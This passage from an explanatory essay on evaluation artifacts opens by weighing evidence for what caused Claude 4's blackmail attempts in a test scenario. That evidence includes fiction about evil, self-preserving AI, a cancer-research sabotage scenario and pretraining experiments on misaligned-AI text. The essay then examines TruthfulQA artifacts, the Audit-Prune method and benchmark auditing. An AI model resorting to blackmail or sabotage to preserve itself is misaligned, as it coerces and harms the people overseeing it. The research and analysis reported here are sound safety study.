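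From this and other evidence, Kutasov and colleagues infer that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly. Anthropic made a stronger claim in a post on X, saying it believed that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*). News reports simplified the claim further, as in Leistner's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*.

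The success of the good stories is weak evidence that bad stories caused the misbehaviour, because a mitigation can work without reversing the cause. Ethical advice to users also nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, but that doesn't show that Claude resorted to blackmail because it had read bad advice. Xiao and Aranguri's experiment with swapped preference pairs had the same weakness.

The experiment with stories also lacked a placebo. The researchers compared models trained on the stories with models that skipped that stage, but didn't report a comparison with models trained on 14 million tokens of stories about kind people, or about gardening. Given what pirate training can do, some of the effect might come from any additional training, though the drop from 65% to 19% is large enough that the stories' content probably contributed. Kutasov and colleagues say they are uncertain what the stories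 need to contain. They had thought that showing good psychological health might be important, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

Another experiment supports the idea that Claude's expectations of AIs in general played a part. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The effect of its safety training seems to have depended partly on the model playing Claude. But it still misbehaved quite often under its own name, and the result doesn't show where its expectations of other AIs came from. The similar behaviour of other companies' models doesn't show this either. They were probably trained on many of the same stories, but they were also tested in the same scenario, whose designers had made blackmail look like the only way to succeed. A model could work that out from the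 emails without having been trained on stories about evil AIs.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from outside Anthropic. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AIs notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered its measured rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

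The increase matters most here because it shows that training on text about badly behaved AIs can make a model behave worse. The fall to 9% is another example of a mitigation working, and it has the same limits as Anthropic's. Even the increase doesn't show that such text was the main source of Claude's blackmail. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers added synthetic documents in chosen amounts. Claude, by contrast, was trained on whatever its pretraining data happened to contain, which would include news, research papers and forum arguments about dangerous AI as well as fiction.

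There is fairly good evidence that Claude 4's safety training didn't cover this kind of situation, and it is reasonable to think that expectations from pretraining shaped the model's behaviour instead. It is a plausible guess that those expectations originally came from stories about evil AI, but Kutasov and colleagues report no experiment that removes such stories. To test this, researchers could pretrain one model without them and another without an equal amount of unrelated fiction, give both the same later training, and compare how often they resort to blackmail. Similar rates wouldn't rule out a contribution from the stories, because the remaining news and forum posts might produce much the same expectations.

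## What does a systematic procedure add to fixing artifacts case by case?

Training Claude on near copies of the blackmail test corrected the failure people had noticed but did less to correct others. Benchmark makers risk the same result when they repair a dataset one artifact at a time. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers mostly check datasets ad hoc, after a model has already shown a problem. Under a systematic procedure, researchers would instead run a fixed set of checks before releasing a dataset and again after every repair. Researchers have tried both approaches on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods.

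### The patches to TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans presented 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. For example, a model asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds should say that they pass through the digestive system, not that watermelons grow in your stomach. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Each question came with right and wrong reference answers to help with grading. Models answered in their own words, so the reference answers included many paraphrases to cover different ways of making the same claim.

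Those paraphrases became an artifact in the multiple-choice version, which had one right answer and four or five wrong ones. If two options both mean that a song is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only right answer. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that someone who ruled out such options and otherwise picked the odd one out could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Their program, which used a Gemini model to apply these two tricks, got about two thirds right.

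The TruthfulQA team had seen a draft of the criticism and repaired the benchmark quickly. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a two-choice version the day before the criticism came out. It pairs the right answer with one wrong answer. The team chose each wrong answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the right answer in format and length.

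Evans and colleagues also argued that earlier results were probably still valid. If models had been exploiting the extra options, capable models should have done better with many options than with two, but nearly all of them did worse. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It scores 80% with two options and 68% with five. If the odd-one-out trick gives it a quarter of the answers it doesn't know, its five-option score rises eight points to 76%, which is still below its two-option score.

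Six months later, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to choose between the two answers without the question, and it was right 83% of the time. They found a similar pattern in HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Other researchers had picked out a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which models prompted with only the options did worse than on the full set. But a model fine-tuned to answer from the options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

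Some of the 83% on TruthfulQA probably reflects knowledge, since a model can reject the claim about watermelons without being told the question. To separate knowledge from artifacts, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a classifier that knows nothing about the world. It receives only six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
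- how much of it consists of hedges such as "probably"
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its words are

The classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of individual answers as true or false, with an AUROC of 0.715. Its main cue was negation, which opens about 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592.

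Whether this is an artifact depends on the task, as it did with "amazing" in film reviews. Many misconceptions are beliefs that something happens when it doesn't, so the truth is often "nothing happens", and negation would probably predict truth in any fairly chosen set of questions about superstitions. The correlation is still a serious flaw in a general test of whether a model can recognise true statements.

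### How Audit-Prune works

Namjoo and colleagues didn't write new answers. They devised an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that looks for a large subset of the existing pairs in which the six features hardly help. It starts with the 790 questions for which the two-choice version has both answers, and works as follows:

1. Audit the current pairs: fit the classifier to four fifths of them and test it on the rest, in rotation, with both answers to a question in the same fifth.
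2. If the AUROC is above a chosen threshold, here 0.53, give each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the pattern.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score.
4. Refit the classifier to the remaining pairs and repeat from the audit until the AUROC is at or below the threshold.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUROC over the threshold. Repeat until none can.

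The score for pair $i$ is

$$b_i = \sum_{f\,:\;\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar\Delta_f > 0} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|.$$

Here $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the true answer's value on feature $f$ minus the false answer's, in standard deviations, $\bar\Delta_f$ is the average of that difference over all pairs, and $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for the feature. The sum includes only features for which $\Delta_{i,f}$ and $\bar\Delta_f$ have the same sign. Suppose true answers tend to have more negations and more words, with weights of 0.8 and 0.3. A pair whose true answer has two standard deviations more negations but is one standard deviation shorter scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and its length adds nothing. If the false answer has the extra negations and the true answer is one standard deviation longer, the score is only 0.3. The algorithm therefore tends to keep pairs that go against the pattern, which offset some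 of the pairs that follow it.

Refitting matters because each removal changes which pairs stand out. When Namjoo and colleagues ranked the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583. With refitting, the algorithm reached 0.528 and kept 476 pairs, including 89 it had removed and later restored. The algorithm doesn't always find the largest possible subset, since it kept 497 pairs at a threshold of 0.57 but 536 at the stricter 0.56.

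The algorithm removed pairs until the score was low enough, so the fall from 0.715 to 0.528 is not a held-out result. The removals also changed what the benchmark covers. It kept 78 of the 100 questions in the general category of misconceptions, but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions and 1 of the 10 about politics.

### Checks on the cleaned version

An older method, *adversarial filtering*, removes examples that simple classifiers predict easily, without anyone having to identify the cue. Namjoo and colleagues adapted a well-known version, AFLite, to answer pairs. They embedded each answer with a language model, trained 64 classifiers on random halves of the pairs, removed the ten pairs that the classifiers predicted most reliably, and repeated the process. With 476 pairs left, the six features still had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 after Audit-Prune and 0.715 after random removal.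 The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it uses the features that Audit-Prune was built to balance. AFLite may have removed cues that those features don't measure.

The cleaning changed the models' ranking little. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between scores on the 476 pairs and on the full set was 0.915. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation averaged 0.961 and was below 0.915 in 8% of cases. Either the artifact had little effect on how these models ranked, or it helped most of them by similar amounts. Most of the models are small and old, including GPT-2, so we can infer little from this result about today's leading models.

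In a further test, the researchers trained nine classifiers on language models' representations of the TruthfulQA answers and tested them on two new sets of 131 answer pairs. In the first set, the cues point the wrong way. For example, one true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The second set has naturally written answers. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy in choosing the true answer, where guessing would give 50%.

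| Training data | Cues reversed | Natural answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| Random 476 pairs | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| Cleaned 476 pairs | 58.5% | 60.6% |

Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed pairs, and none changed significantly on natural answers. Removing pairs at random, as a control, didn't help, so the gain depends on which pairs the algorithm removed.

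Of the five claims people conflate when they blame an artifact, this work most firmly establishes that the artifact is present. It also provides fairly good evidence that classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn the cue and that pruning reduces their reliance on it. But people mostly use the benchmark to test finished models, not to train classifiers, and the stable rankings provide no evidence that the cue explains much of the difference between models' scores.

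Other cues could remain in the 476 pairs, because the six features don't capture topic, most individual words or the way words combine. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a low AUROC doesn't prove the subset is free of leaks, and they don't report how well a language model does on the cleaned pairs without the questions. Someone could fine-tune Chandak and colleagues' Qwen model on just the options from the cleaned pairs and, separately, on just the options from 476 randomly chosen pairs. If it scored about as well on both, the six features would account for little of the original 83%.

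Namjoo and colleagues also ran the audit on 13 other datasets. HaluEval QA, a dataset for detecting made-up answers, was the worst, with an AUROC of 0.973. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, and without the length-related features the AUROC falls to 0.544. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and those examples have the same flaw. SNLI's hypotheses are the best-known case of an artifact, but its AUROC was only 0.591, so an investigator who relied on these six features would have rated it as a mild case.

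### Why filtering doesn't finish the job

A filter can remove the cues one model uses and leave those a stronger model can find. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the options without the question, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov dropped every item it got right at least five times. Random guessing would get 2.7% of items right that often. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without seeing the questions.

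Some of that is probably legal knowledge. For example, one wrong option replaces the civil code's "minor everyday transactions" with "various everyday transactions", and a model that knows the code can reject it. The exam still doesn't test what it should if a model can answer many items correctly by recognising real law. Ovcharov also ran the test on LEXam, another law benchmark, and found no leak, because its options are phrases such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. This format prevents the problem for both weak and strong models.

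Schwartz and Stanovsky make a more general case against filtering in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Take a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears equally often with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the two-word phrases, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing the phrases too, so that "very good" is labelled negative half the time, and the examples would then teach the model nothing. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes everything a model could learn. The paper leaves open whether a useful point exists between too little balancing and too much.

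Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that perfectly balanced data would be desirable. Readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model trained on such data would not learn them. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, where default assumptions can do harm.

Balancing can still remove some harmful correlations and help a model generalise, as the paper itself accepts, even if it can't remove them all. The effect also depends on the type of feature. Balancing away an irrelevant one, such as a director's name in a film review, does little harm, but *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports that a model performs significantly worse when features that affect meaning are removed from its representations.

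The argument is also weaker for test sets, which don't have to teach a model anything. A test only needs to balance the part of each item that shouldn't be enough to answer it. The second version of the VQA dataset does this by pairing each question with two images that call for different answers, so the question and image together still determine the answer. TruthfulQA could try using every answer as the right one for one question and the wrong one for another. That would work for "nothing happens", but the claim that watermelons grow in stomachs is false whatever the question, so the rule would exclude many of the falsehoods the benchmark was meant to cover.

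Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the reference. On mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter checker agreed almost perfectly with an exact rule-based grader (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), while agreement was only 0.26 for multiple-choice results. The method needs questions specific enough to have one recognisable answer, and the checker can make mistakes. For TruthfulQA, it would mean returning to something like the 2021 format, which had no options to exploit.

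### Automated audits of whole benchmarks

In 2026 researchers began to use AI agents to inspect benchmarks on a large scale. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 read the instructions, software environment and grading of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having at least one major problem, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety and alignment, where grading is often complicated.

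Wang and colleagues checked the tool by comparing its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of AI agents, had proposed independently. An earlier Claude model running the audit found 14 of the 21 problems the repairs addressed, or 17 counting partial matches. Ten of its 24 findings on those tasks didn't fully match a repair. On two science benchmarks with lists of known problems, 50% and 41% of the findings matched fully. The lists are incomplete, so some unmatched findings are probably real. But if only half the tasks flagged in the large audit had major problems, the overall rate would be about 13% instead of 25.7%.

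Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It also changed the models' ranking. We wouldn't expect removing tasks at random to raise the average. But if the tool tends to flag tasks that are difficult but fair, removing those could explain some of the rise.

Most of these problems are missing instructions, missing software, and tests that reject correct solutions, rather than dataset artifacts. Benchmark makers need both statistical audits and agents that read one task at a time. Such an agent could miss the pattern with "nobody" in SNLI, which a statistical audit would find, but the audit would miss a wrong label that fits no pattern.

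### Comparing the two practices

Patching a single flaw usually takes less work than a systematic audit. For TruthfulQA, noticing, understanding and correcting the flaw took little time. A systematic audit also needs little computing time. Brown and colleagues audited the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, in 36 minutes on a single graphics processor. Most of the extra work is people deciding which cues are illegitimate and checking the repair. To get 131 pairs with reversed cues, Namjoo and colleagues generated 240, screened them, and verified the remaining pairs against sources.

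The systematic method doesn't always give the better repair. Brown and colleagues compared hand-written filters for VSI-Bench with an automated method that repeatedly removed the questions a text-only model predicted best. Each removed 54% of the questions. Seeing the video improved a fine-tuned model's score by 12.4 points on the original benchmark, 16.7 after the hand-written filters, 14.1–14.7 after automated pruning within each type of question, and about 12 after random removal. People who understood the benchmark did better than the algorithm, but it took the comparison with random removal to show that either repair had worked.

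Systematic audits produce more false alarms than case-by-case work because they test many things that nobody had reason to suspect. In Namjoo and colleagues' audit, 12 of the 13 other datasets had an AUROC significantly above chance. One was PIQA, a test of physical common sense, whose AUROC of 0.509 is too close to chance to matter in practice. Accuracy can also mislead. The classifier labelled 75% of the options in OpenBookQA correctly, but labelling every option as incorrect would achieve the same accuracy, since three in four are incorrect. Case-by-case work also produces false alarms when a test introduces new difficulties. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* gave RoBERTa non-entailed hypotheses that share most or all of their words with the premise. The model scored 93.6% on examples from ordinary MNLI data but 56.2% on those from HANS, which often require grammar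 that is rare in MNLI.

Others can see what a systematic audit covered, repeat it, and add to it. A patch deals only with what somebody happened to notice, and nobody looks further until the next complaint. An audit also misses causes that its features or model can't detect, and the choice of method matters a great deal. Brown and colleagues' two automated methods, one based on a language model and one on hand-made features, selected largely different questions for removal.

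Every repair also makes scores harder to compare. A result reported as "TruthfulQA" may now refer to free answers, the old multiple-choice options, two choices, or the 476 cleaned pairs. Pruning can also change the mix of questions. The filters for VSI-Bench removed 85.7% of one type of question about directions and 2.3% of an easier type, so Brown and colleagues released the result as a separate benchmark. Audit-Prune makes comparison easier because anyone with the published code can rebuild the same 476 pairs and score old and new models on both versions.

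A quick patch is enough when the cause is known and the repair removes it by design. If the right answer is too often option A, shuffling the options solves the problem for every model without an audit to confirm it. Searching for a stray tag in the training data and deleting it also works, provided that nothing else in the data gives the same information. A patch is also reasonable when a test is for internal use and a wrong score would do little harm. It isn't enough when people use the scores to choose between models or to judge whether one is safe, or when the repair means removing items that a particular model found easy.

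### A procedure

For those more serious cases, the evidence above and in the earlier experiments suggests working in the following order. Each step lists what researchers should know before moving to the next.

1. Write down what the task is and which parts of an item shouldn't be enough to solve it. Go on once people who know the subject agree which cues would be legitimate.
2. Audit the data with simple features and with a model fine-tuned on part of the input, and subtract what that model could do before fine-tuning. Go on if the remaining advantage is large enough to matter and exceeds the variation between seeds. Otherwise, publish the result with the smallest effect the audit could have detected.
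3. Find out whether the models of interest use the cue, by editing it or by training a matched control. Go on if their answers change more than they do after a neutral edit of similar size. If they don't, report the audit beside the scores and leave the data alone.
4. Estimate how much of the score or behaviour the cue explains, using items of equal difficulty on which it misleads. Go on if the effect could change a ranking or a decision.
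5. Repair the data, preferably by changing the format so that the cue can't occur, and otherwise by rewriting or pruning. Accept the repair if it does better than an equally large random change, and if a stronger model that played no part in it can't recover the advantage.
6. Release the result under a new name, with scores for the same models on both versions. Repeat the audit when a much more capable model appears, since it may find cues that earlier models missed.
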